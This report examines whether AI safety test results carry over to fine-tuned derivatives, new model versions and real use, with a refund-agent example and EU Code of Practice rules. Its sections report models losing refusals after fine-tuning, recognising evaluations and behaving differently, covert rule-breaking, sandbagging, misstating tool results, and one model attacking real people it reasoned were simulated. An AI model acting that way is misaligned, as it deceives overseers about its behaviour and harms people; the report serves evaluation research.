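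Developers usually teach a model to refuse late in training, after it has learned language and facts from an enormous amount of text. Shang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) that this late stage uses relatively little data and often changes the weights only modestly. Later training on a new task, such as handling refunds or solving mathematics problems, adjusts the same weights and can overwrite the refusals because the new examples don't depend on them.

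Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether fine-tuning makes a model less safe because of the new content or because of the training process. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on general questions with answers written by people, then repeated the training with the same questions and the model's own answers. The model trained on its own answers complied with far fewer harmful requests. The training process was the same both times, so most of the loss of safety seems to come from content or a style that is new to the model.

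#### The same recipe, different scores

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two public collections of about 14,600 questions and answers, neither of which included safety-related questions. They also fine-tuned the models on their own answers. They repeated each training run five times and saved the model at five stages, which produced 150 checkpoints in total. They then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each checkpoint fulfilled.

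Fine-tuning on the human-written answers made both models considerably more harmful in every case. The size of the increase varied between runs that differed only in their *random seed*, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the model trained with one seed fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests and the model trained with another fulfilled 82%, a difference of about 40 requests. Part of that gap may come from randomness in the answers. For example, when one model was asked twice to insult Asian students, it scolded the user the first time and wrote the insults the second time.

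A safety score for a fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence about the training recipe that produced it. If the shop repeated somebody else's training exactly, its model could still score several points worse than the one in the record. Even a second test of the same checkpoint may give a different score, and a difference of a point or two doesn't show that the first score was wrong. For this reason, the record should include how many times the testers ran each request and how much the results varied.

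GPT-4o-mini was an exception, fulfilling fewer unsafe requests after Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after training, and a mention of a safety evaluation appeared in the service's log. Such measures may protect customers, but they mean that results from open models can't be used to predict what will happen on a hosted service.

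### How much safety is lost

Many studies report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests to which a model gives an answer that a judge considers harmful. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate for five models before and after fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. The paper calls them five families, although three are versions of Qwen. Each figure below averages three sets of harmful requests, and the figures after fine-tuning also average four tasks. The last column shows the effect of a repair that Wang and colleagues then applied.

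| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% |
| Average | 32.2% | 39.9% | 28.4% |

Fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate by 7.7 percentage points, but it hardly affected GLM. The rate fell slightly in three of the 20 combinations of model and task.

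*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu et al., 2026) tested ten models already fine-tuned for jobs such as medicine, finance and programming. Their average attack success rate was 53.8%, compared with 44.5% for the models they came from. The rate rose from 25.7% to 58.0% for a version of Phi-4-mini for reasoning in Chinese. It fell only for a Russian-language version of Llama-3.2-1B, from 40.5% to 32.1%.

These levels don't show that the models in *NeST* were less safe than those in *SafeGene*, because *NeST* used jailbreaks, *SafeGene* used standard sets of harmful instructions, and the two papers used different models as judges. The choice of judge alone can change the level greatly. The main judge in *SafeGene* put the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B at 42.9%, while a second judge found 80 successful attacks in a sample of 2,400 answers, or about 3%. Both judges found that fine-tuning had made the model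 less safe, so the direction of the change is more reliable than either level. The shop should compare an original and its derivative only when the same judge has marked both on the same requests.

### Close relatives can behave very differently

Averages are little help to a buyer who has to choose one derivative. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared published derivatives of two small models with the originals on 15 benchmarks. The table shows how the seven fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B differed from the original, in points out of 100. A minus sign means that the derivative did worse.

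| Derivative | Handling harmful requests | Handling cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
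| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |

The results for harmful requests range over 20 points, although all seven models have the same parent. Vikhr, the only one to improve on harmful requests, appears to be the Russian-language model that also improved on a different test in *NeST*.

The derivatives' names are a poor guide to how their behavior changed. "Abliterated" is a common label for models whose makers have tried to strip out refusals, yet that version lost only 1.9 points. "FC" stands for function calling, the tool use that the refund agent needs. Three derivatives have that label. The two based on Llama lost 1.1 and 5.7 points on harmful requests. The third, a version of Qwen3-1.7B, gained 18.5 points but did 29.7 points worse at accepting harmless requests. A shop that looked only at the scores on harmful requests might choose a model that turned away honest customers.

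Capability results didn't carry over reliably either. All 11 fine-tuned models in the two families scored lower than their parent models on knowledge and reasoning, by between 0.6 and 16.9 points. Han and Takahashi chose varied models with informative documentation, including some that people had made unsafe on purpose, so their averages may not hold for public derivatives in general. Still, the drops vary so widely that a parent model's score is a bad substitute for testing the fine-tuned model.

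### Recording a model's ancestry

Anyone with a copy of an open model can modify it and upload the result, and someone else can then modify that. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a policy proposal, argues that responsibility becomes harder to trace with each modification, and that nothing ensures the new version is tested for safety before people use it. The new version may also come with a copy of the original model card, describing refusals that the new version no longer makes.

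Chae and colleagues, who surveyed 500 model cards, propose a *safety card* for open models. The card states that its results apply only to one release and checkpoint, and that safety properties "do not automatically transfer" to derivatives. Anyone who makes a derivative should test its safety again, at least by spot-checking the most important scenarios. They should also mark which parts of the old card still hold and add their changes to the record of the model's ancestry.

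The ancestry section covers more than the model whose weights the developer started from. Suppose the shop fine-tunes an open model on 9,000 replies, and another company's chatbot wrote some of them. Its entry could look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Starting model | An open model, with the exact checkpoint and its checksum |
| Merging or changes to the architecture | None |
| Other models that influenced it | Another company's chatbot wrote 2,000 of the 9,000 replies |
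| What those models may have passed on | Tone, and perhaps habits of refusing |
| Safety tests since the change | Refusals tested again; data leaks not tested again |

The third row matters because a model can pick up another model's behaviors without sharing any of its weights. If researchers later found that the chatbot tended to reveal customer data, the shop would know from this row to check its own model for the same fault.

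The template treats ancestry as more important than test scores, which are optional. Chae and colleagues reason that nobody can fully understand a model's safety without knowing what influenced it. A card could therefore trace a model's ancestry perfectly and include no benchmark results. The shop would need both, because Han and Takahashi's table shows that it couldn't have used ancestry alone to tell which of the seven Llama derivatives to avoid.

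### What the rule costs small developers

The template is long, and Chae and colleagues discuss the objection that disclosure rules burden developers, crowd out more useful information and can reduce competition. They reply that this criticism mostly concerns notices for ordinary consumers, whereas readers of a safety card have the technical skill to use it. This answers the concern about readers, but not the question of who pays for the tests.

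Fine-tuning is now so cheap that a full set of new tests could easily cost more than the change. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $17 to $38 for each run on GPT-4o-mini. A requirement to repeat every test the original developer ran, including any that need human experts, would end many small projects. It would also encourage people to publish derivatives without disclosing that they were derived from another model.

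A spot check takes much less work. The benchmark Fraser and colleagues used has 440 requests, and a small model marks the answers. The shop could run such a set, along with some harmless requests, on its original and fine-tuned models in an afternoon. More demanding tests make sense when the training data gives a reason for them. For example, a collection of hacking exercises might teach a model a lot about computer hacking, but several thousand refund conversations are unlikely to.

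Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service could also run the tests for their customers, as OpenAI seems to do to some extent. This would spread the cost of building the tests over many small developers. These tests wouldn't cover people who fine-tune open models on their own computers.

### Repairs that several models can share

The case for retesting every derivative might be weaker if lost refusals were easy to restore. Wang and colleagues compare a safe model with a deliberately weakened copy and train a small add-on that restores the difference. They then attach the same add-on to each fine-tuned version of the model and adjust its strength using a few examples. On average, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 28.4%, below the original 32.2%, while accuracy on the new tasks stayed at about 90%.

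The repair was incomplete for two of the five models, which the average doesn't show. Qwen2.5-7B was still 0.8 points more vulnerable than before fine-tuning, and Qwen3-1.7B was 4.0 points more vulnerable. Wang and colleagues tested only single text requests, so the add-on might not work against a customer who keeps arguing, or in an agent with tools.

The repair in *NeST* had a much larger effect. Behrouzi and colleagues find the neurons in the original model that respond most strongly to harmful requests, then retrain only those neurons in each derivative. The average attack success rate across the ten derivatives fell from 53.8% to 0.8%, with none above 1.6%. The training and test requests came from the same collection, although only the test used jailbreaks. Attack success rate also doesn't measure whether a model still helps honest users.

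Han and Takahashi did measure that side effect. Their repair needs no training; they extract it once from the original model and apply it to all its derivatives. It improved the Llama derivatives' handling of harmful requests by about 8.5 points on average, more than the 4.9 they had lost, with little change in how often they refused harmless ones. The 4.9-point loss is an average over eight models because it includes the version of Llama from before its instruction training. On the Qwen derivatives, gains in safety came with a larger loss of helpfulness. Han and Takahashi didn't test attacks designed to defeat the repaired models.

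Shang and colleagues tried to prevent the loss by training an ordinary model to imitate SafeLM, an existing small model whose initial training had included safety material throughout. SafeLM kept its refusals well under fine-tuning but was weak at other tasks. They had the ordinary model write responses to safety prompts, and trained it to match SafeLM's predictions for each next word. When they then fine-tuned it on mathematics, its attack success rate rose by 5.0 points, compared with 11.6 for a similar model with only the usual late safety training. It also scored 48.2% on general tasks, while SafeLM scored 27.4%.

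These results are good evidence that safety training can carry over, at least between fairly small models. Developers also have a practical reason to record a model's ancestry, because most of these repairs work only on derivatives of a known original or on models with a compatible architecture. But none of the methods restores safety uniformly enough for a buyer to skip the spot check. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for finding and repairing this kind of damage, lists as an open question whether repairs last through repeated fine-tuning.

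Repairing a model also changes its weights, so the result is a new derivative. The shop should therefore repair the model before testing the exact checkpoint it plans to deploy, and test again whenever it retrains on newer complaints.

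## When a model can tell that it is being tested

A tester can narrow most gaps between a test and real use by adding what the test lacked. The shop can add photographs or more hostile customers, and reweight the results if the mix of requests is wrong. These fixes don't help if the agent recognises simulated customers and treats them differently from real ones. Being in a test would then affect the agent's behaviour in every test case, so adding more simulated complaints would only make the shop surer of how the agent treats them.

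### What a clean test leaves open

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong a tester can be when a model's behaviour depends on a feature of the input that is rare in tests but common in use. In a *black-box* test, the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The feature need not have anything to do with recognising tests. For example, a self-driving car tested mostly on dry roads poses the same problem for an owner who lives somewhere snowy.

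The argument uses four quantities:

- ε is the share of test inputs that have the feature.
- δ is the share of real inputs that have it.
- L is the difference in failure rate between inputs with the feature and inputs without it.
- m is the number of tests.

Now take two models, a safe one that ignores the feature and an unsafe one that fails when the feature is present. They behave identically on everything else. If no test input has the feature, the two models produce the same results, and the chance of that is (1 − ε)ᵐ. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the real failure rate from the test results will be wrong, for at least one of the two models, by an average of at least:

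(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose the unsafe refund agent pays every wrong claim that has the feature and no others, so L is 1. If 40% of real claims have the feature, the true failure rate is 0% for the safe agent and 40% for the unsafe one. An estimate on the wrong side of the 20% midpoint is off by at least 20 percentage points. When the two agents' test results are identical, the tester's estimate will be on the wrong side at least half the time for one of them, so the average error for that agent is at least 10 points. The table shows how this minimum error changes with more tests.

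| Number of tests | Feature in 1 test input in 1,000 | Feature in no test input |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.4 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 3.7 points | 10 points |
| 3,000 | 0.5 points | 10 points |

The middle column shows the familiar problem of rare failures, which the shop can solve by running enough tests. The last column applies when the feature is that the customer is real. Simulated customers never have this feature, so the error stays the same however many tests the shop runs.

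The proof assumes that the two models behave identically when the feature is absent, and that their outputs always differ when it is present. It also assumes that the tests are independent draws from one source, and that the tester has no inputs from real use and can't look inside the model. If the shop could test on real claims, 40% of its test inputs would have the feature, and the chance of missing it in ten tests would be 0.6%.

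Srivastava also considers testers who choose each question based on the previous answers. This doesn't help them if the feature is scattered at random over all possible inputs. But such a feature is about as rare in use as in tests, so the guaranteed minimum error is tiny, at most 0.025 points if one input in 1,000 has the feature. To get a large error against these testers, Srivastava has to assume that someone in the deployment holds a secret key that activates the unsafe behaviour.

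Srivastava suggests looking inside the model with a *probe*, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, here to detect whether the unsafe behaviour is switched on. If the probe is right 90% of the time, the paper's formula requires about 62,000 samples from real use, and as many from tests, to estimate the failure rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Someone who could run the model on real inputs and grade its answers would need only about 740 inputs for the same precision. Much of the probe's advantage therefore comes from access to real inputs, which the black-box tester didn't have.

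These are worst cases, and Srivastava writes that they don't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. The proof shows that a dangerous model can pass a test. Experiments are needed to find out whether current models recognise tests and behave differently when they do.

### Recognising a test and mentioning it

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of the runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure alone doesn't show that the model concluded it was being evaluated or that it acted on the possibility.

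Models can find realistic tests hard to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The models did little better than chance when asked to tell transcripts of these tests from transcripts of real use. But those models are older than Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify.

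A model may be able to recognise a test without mentioning it. Williams and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who replayed ChatGPT conversations, measured both recognition and mentions of testing for GPT-5.2. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also searched the original model's written reasoning for remarks about being evaluated and for *metagaming*, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task.

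| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a test of software repair | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The separate copy recognised almost every traditional test, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. But in the software test, the model's reasoning never mentioned an evaluation. A record that gives only how often the model's reasoning mentions an evaluation could therefore greatly understate how recognisable the test was.

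Nearly all of the 26.8% for scheming tests comes from one large test about sabotaging safety research, in which the rate was 43.7%. In most of the other 14 scheming tests, the rate was below 1%. An average over a collection of tests can hide a high rate in one of them, so a record should give the rate for each test.

Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals because some awareness of being tested never appears in the written reasoning. This is a strong argument for access, but the internal signals need checking too. A signal that responds to exam-style wording would also respond to a student's homework, and GPT-5.2 mistook some real conversations of that kind for tests.

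### Behaving differently

The most direct way to find out whether a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour is to change the suspicion and keep the task the same. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues did this in 2025 by editing the reasoning of OpenAI models that they had trained not to scheme. They then counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25*, removing remarks about being evaluated raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, adding such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

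The training also made the models more likely to mention evaluations, with the rate for o4-mini rising from 0.9% to 5.5%. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognizing tests better. This is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because most runs still did not mention evaluations, but the models could also have recognized tests without saying so, which would have added to the effect.

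Suspicion can also make a model look worse. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published a comparison of how six models behaved in a test called "Respecting warnings" and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that every model respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

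A model's belief about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected the warning 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its input, it respected the warning only 22.8% of the time. This makes sense, since a model on guard against planted text has a reason to ignore a warning in its input.

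Hsu and Arnesen matched the test and real cases only approximately, and six models are a small sample. The models that guessed right may also have had easier cases. Still, these results are good evidence that nobody can correct for test awareness by assuming the true failure rate is always higher than the measured one. OpenAI adds that models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often they would fail.

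#### When the suspicion is wrong

A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation by AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

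Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that a test can overstate failures. A wrong payment to a simulated customer is good evidence that the agent can make such payments, but weak evidence of how often it will make them to real customers. The shop shouldn't dismiss the payment just because the agent noted that the customer's name looked invented, since real customers can have odd names too.

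### What developers and testers conclude

In its 2026 risk report, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than its researchers believe, and that this weakens behavioural tests as evidence of good intentions. The company has made its tests more realistic by starting some of them from real internal transcripts, but it also intends to keep separate lines of argument for its conclusions.

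Apollo Research found no severe misbehaviour in preliminary tests of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned evaluations so often that Apollo thought the tests had produced little evidence either way. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the passage from Anthropic's system card that reports this. AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but wrote that it couldn't rule out that awareness of the evaluation had changed the models' behaviour.

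Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, gives the general reason for this caution. A clean result, like a red team's failure to find anything, is informative only if the test would probably have caught a model with bad aims. If the test would catch only one such model in five, passing lowers the odds of bad aims by at most a fifth. Redwood suggests measuring how well models can recognise tests and control what appears in their reasoning, and using the results to decide how much weight to give a clean assessment.

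When a model can tell that it is being tested, it is better to look for a test that the model treats like real use, and check that it does, than to use the problem as an excuse for ignoring every good result. If every good result were ignored, nobody would have a reason to run the tests.

### Testing on real conversations

Replaying real conversations is the most developed attempt at this. Williams and colleagues used real users' messages, so the input contained few of the signs that reveal an artificial test. In the earlier table, the replayed conversations are close to real use on all three measures and far from the tests for scheming and cheating. The rates for replay are slightly lower than those for real use, so there is no sign that GPT-5.2 identified the replays as tests.

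A model that is about as suspicious of being tested in an evaluation as in real use may still behave differently in the two. The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the rates in real use, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
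| Mentioning an evaluation in its reasoning | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Presenting facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

The first forecast is the most impressive because misstatements about tools more than tripled, which anyone relying on the previous model's record would have missed. The last forecast failed seriously. It predicted that invented facts would become half as common, but they became more common.

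Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before.

#### How strong a test of the forecasts this was

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The model was already out by then, so a developer couldn't have used the new forecasts to decide whether to release it.

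The researchers had also predicted that replay would beat the simple assumption of no change from GPT-5.2, but it didn't. A copying error in the registered analysis put GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simple assumption look worse than it was. Correcting the error removed replay's overall advantage. The researchers deserve credit for reporting this, and it shows why forecasts should be recorded before the outcome is known.

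The study also left out traffic from businesses that connect to the models through their own software, which would include the shop's agent. It left out conversations with attached files too, such as customers' photographs.

#### Replaying an agent's work

Tools make replay harder. A refund agent may look up an order that the original clerk never opened, and the tester can't let an untested agent use the live payment system to get the result. Williams and colleagues studied this problem using about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff. They had a second language model simulate the tools, with access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

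They then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of endings to the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

The result is encouraging, but the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator against this judge, and a more capable model may detect signs of simulation that GPT-5.4 did not. OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation even when the task comes from real use.

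Old conversations are also a poor guide to how a product will behave when it can do something new. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for long periods. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that the existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, started monitoring whole sessions, and then restored limited access.

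The shop could combine the two approaches. It has a file of real complaints that its clerks handled, so it can give the agent each customer's opening messages, a copy of the order database from that day, and a payment system that moves no money. Before the launch, it should write down the failure rate it expects. It should then start with a small number of real claims and have staff review them.

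If the live rate turns out higher than the forecast, the shop can replay the live claims in the simulation. The customers' messages are then the same in both cases, so any remaining gap must come from the simulation. The model may have recognized the test, or the copied payment system may have a wrong setting. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to the simulation. They suspect the main cause was a difference between its software and the live service's, which they have since fixed.

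### Which results are most exposed

Results showing low rates of misbehaviour are the most likely to mislead when a model can tell that it is being tested, especially if the tests are easy to recognise. These results measure propensity, and a model that behaves well in a test can be just as able to behave badly elsewhere. A record of such a result should state where the test inputs came from, how often the model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation during the test, and how often it did so in real use. The rate in real use matters because a 5% rate in the test would be alarming if the real-use rate were 0.02% but unremarkable if it were 4%.

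Low scores for dangerous capabilities can also be misleading, because a model might *sandbag*, that is, do worse in a test than it could. Business Standard reports that Anthropic considers several ways this could happen. A person could instruct the model to underperform, or the model could do so by itself, for instance because a low score would improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. A model's failure at a hacking task is therefore weaker evidence about its abilities than a success would be.

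Success is much harder to fake than failure. A model that repairs a program in a test has shown that it can, even if its reasoning mentioned the test, provided that it didn't find the answer online or remember it from training. The shop can probably also rely on the model's score for understanding refund policies, since that score has no obvious connection to any danger and a few dozen real complaints would soon reveal if it was wrong.

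Controls outside the model are the least affected by its ability to tell that it is being tested. If the payment system rejects any refund over $100, it will reject one for $101 whether or not the agent classifies the customer as a tester.

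## Rules for letting old results stand in for new tests

The shop can decide for itself how far to trust an old result. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, sets rules on this for developers of the most capable models. It covers *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms specific to those models. Developers who sign the Code must always assess four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of human control over a model.

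The Commission published the Code in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that developers who follow the Code comply with the Act, which reduces developers' paperwork. At the time, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral voiced support, while Meta said it wouldn't sign. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could begin to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

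The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. The shop isn't one of them, but it has to make the same kind of decision about its refund agent.

### What a developer need not repeat

Before selling a model in the EU, a developer that follows the chapter carries out a full risk assessment. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It then sends the results to the Commission's AI Office in a *Model Report*. Certain later changes require another full assessment, but the developer does not have to repeat the parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate".

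The chapter defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risk. It sets no maximum age for a result and no limit on how much the model may have changed. Suppose a developer has tested whether its model gives dangerous advice about growing viruses. The result is probably still appropriate if the developer then lets the model edit spreadsheets, but probably not if it lets the model search scientific papers. The developer makes this judgement itself, although the AI Office can read its reasons.

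Between full assessments, the developer runs tests that need fewer resources, many of them automated, at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or when more users get access. If the results are worrying, it has to look more closely or repeat the full assessment.

An appendix lists the sources of risk that a developer should consider.

| Source of risk | Items listed | Examples |
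|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 14 | Hacking, persuasion, long-term planning, using tools, knowing when it is being evaluated |
| Propensities | 10 | Making things up, discriminating, ignoring the law, colluding with other models |
| Affordances and other sources | 13 | Access to tools, computing power, level of human oversight, number of users, how easily someone could remove the safeguards |

Most of the third list is about the model's surroundings, but the chapter uses "model" loosely. The term can cover versions with different fine-tuning, tools and safeguards, although it means a single version when the developer compares two models. A developer who reuses a result within one "model" may therefore be applying it to a different system.

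The chapter offers some protection against this. Tests must have external validity, which a developer can show by documenting how the test environment differs from real use. They must also match the expected use, for instance by giving the model equivalent tools.

### Comparing a new model with a safe one

A developer can also rely on the assessment of a different model. It has to show, separately for each systemic risk, that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*.

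A model can be a reference if it meets three requirements:

- It has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report, or it was on the market before the chapter was published.
- The developer knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for the developer's own models. For someone else's, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights.
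- There is no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

- The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any *materially different risk scenario*, meaning a new way for the harm to come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on light-weight benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard a negligible margin of error, and small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
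- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk materially, and has no other good reason to think the risk is higher.

If the new model meets these conditions for a risk, the developer doesn't need to have independent outsiders evaluate that risk before release or give them free access to study it afterwards. If the model meets them for every systemic risk the developer has identified, the developer also doesn't have to update the Model Report every six months, which the chapter otherwise requires for a developer's most capable models. Nor does the developer have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe model. The developer still has to do its own testing, decide whether the risks are acceptable and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

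Letting old results stand in for new tests is a sensible way to save work. If a developer makes a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already examined, examining the new version may reveal little. The outsiders' time is better spent on a model that can do something new.

The benchmark condition is harder to meet rigorously than it looks, because a small benchmark could easily miss a real gain in capability. If both models score about 50% on a benchmark of 200 questions, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their scores is about 10 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 4,800 questions, though the developer could manage with fewer by comparing the models question by question.

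The third condition has a different weakness. It covers only known differences, and a developer who hasn't compared the two models' propensities may not know of any. Models with similar scores can behave very differently, as Gupta and colleagues found when they gave tools to Llama and Qwen. The chapter asks developers to leave a safety margin wide enough to allow for missing information, and its other rules require them to test propensities that are relevant to a risk. A developer who followed both rules properly would find many of these differences.

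#### When the reference loses its status

A reference can become unsafe or begin to appear unsafe. For example, researchers might discover that it gives much better help with cyberattacks than anyone thought. A developer that used it to justify a newer model then has six months to find another reference. If the developer can't find one, it must complete every part of the newer model's assessment that it had skipped.

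The six-month deadline covers only the missing assessment work, though six months is a long time for a model to stay on sale after the original argument for its safety has failed. If the discovery also suggests that the newer model's own risks are unacceptable, a separate rule requires the developer to act, by restricting the model or withdrawing it if necessary.

To use this rule, people have to know which models depend on which reference. The shop would need the same information if it used one agent's test results to approve several others. If it later found that the simulated customers in that test had been too polite, it would have to find every agent it had approved based on the results.

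### When an assessment needs updating

A developer must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The chapter gives five examples of such grounds. The right-hand column shows what each might look like for the refund agent.

| Ground for an update | Equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| A condition that the developer listed in advance as undermining its case has come true | The test has reached its six-month expiry date |
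| The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, for example through more training, new tools or more computing power in use | The agent can pay $250 instead of $100, or reasons for longer before it acts |
| People use the model differently, or have built it into different systems | A second retailer sends its returns through the agent |
| A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one | Fraudsters have tricked a rival's agent built on the same model |
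| New developments have undermined the tests' external validity, improved test methods or cast doubt on the assessment | Researchers have found that the model recognises simulated customers |

The first example works only because an earlier rule requires the Model Report to state the foreseeable conditions under which the case for safety would fail. Staufer and colleagues found no such conditions in the 20 older reports they examined.

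Computing power is easy to overlook because a developer can increase it without changing the weights, instructions or tools. The developer can let the model think for longer or make several attempts at once.

If the developer deliberately changes the system, such as by adding a tool, it must finish any update the change requires before customers get the new version. If an update is needed for another reason, the developer has a "reasonable" time after learning of that reason. The shop could adopt the same rule, since it can delay a higher payment limit until someone has looked at the old test, but it can't stop a fraudster from inventing a new trick.

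### A model that gains payment tools

Suppose a developer has a fully assessed model that can read web pages. The developer builds a second model that scores no higher than the first on any relevant benchmark, and sells it with a tool for making payments.

| Benchmark | Reference | New model |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | 64% | 63% |
| Hacking | 41% | 41% |
| Advice on biological weapons | 28% | 27% |

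The new model passes the benchmark condition. Its training and safeguards are much the same, so the developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would increase the risk. The third condition doesn't list affordances, so a new tool matters under that condition only if it gives the developer some other good reason to expect more risk. The decision therefore depends mainly on whether the developer can foresee a materially different risk scenario.

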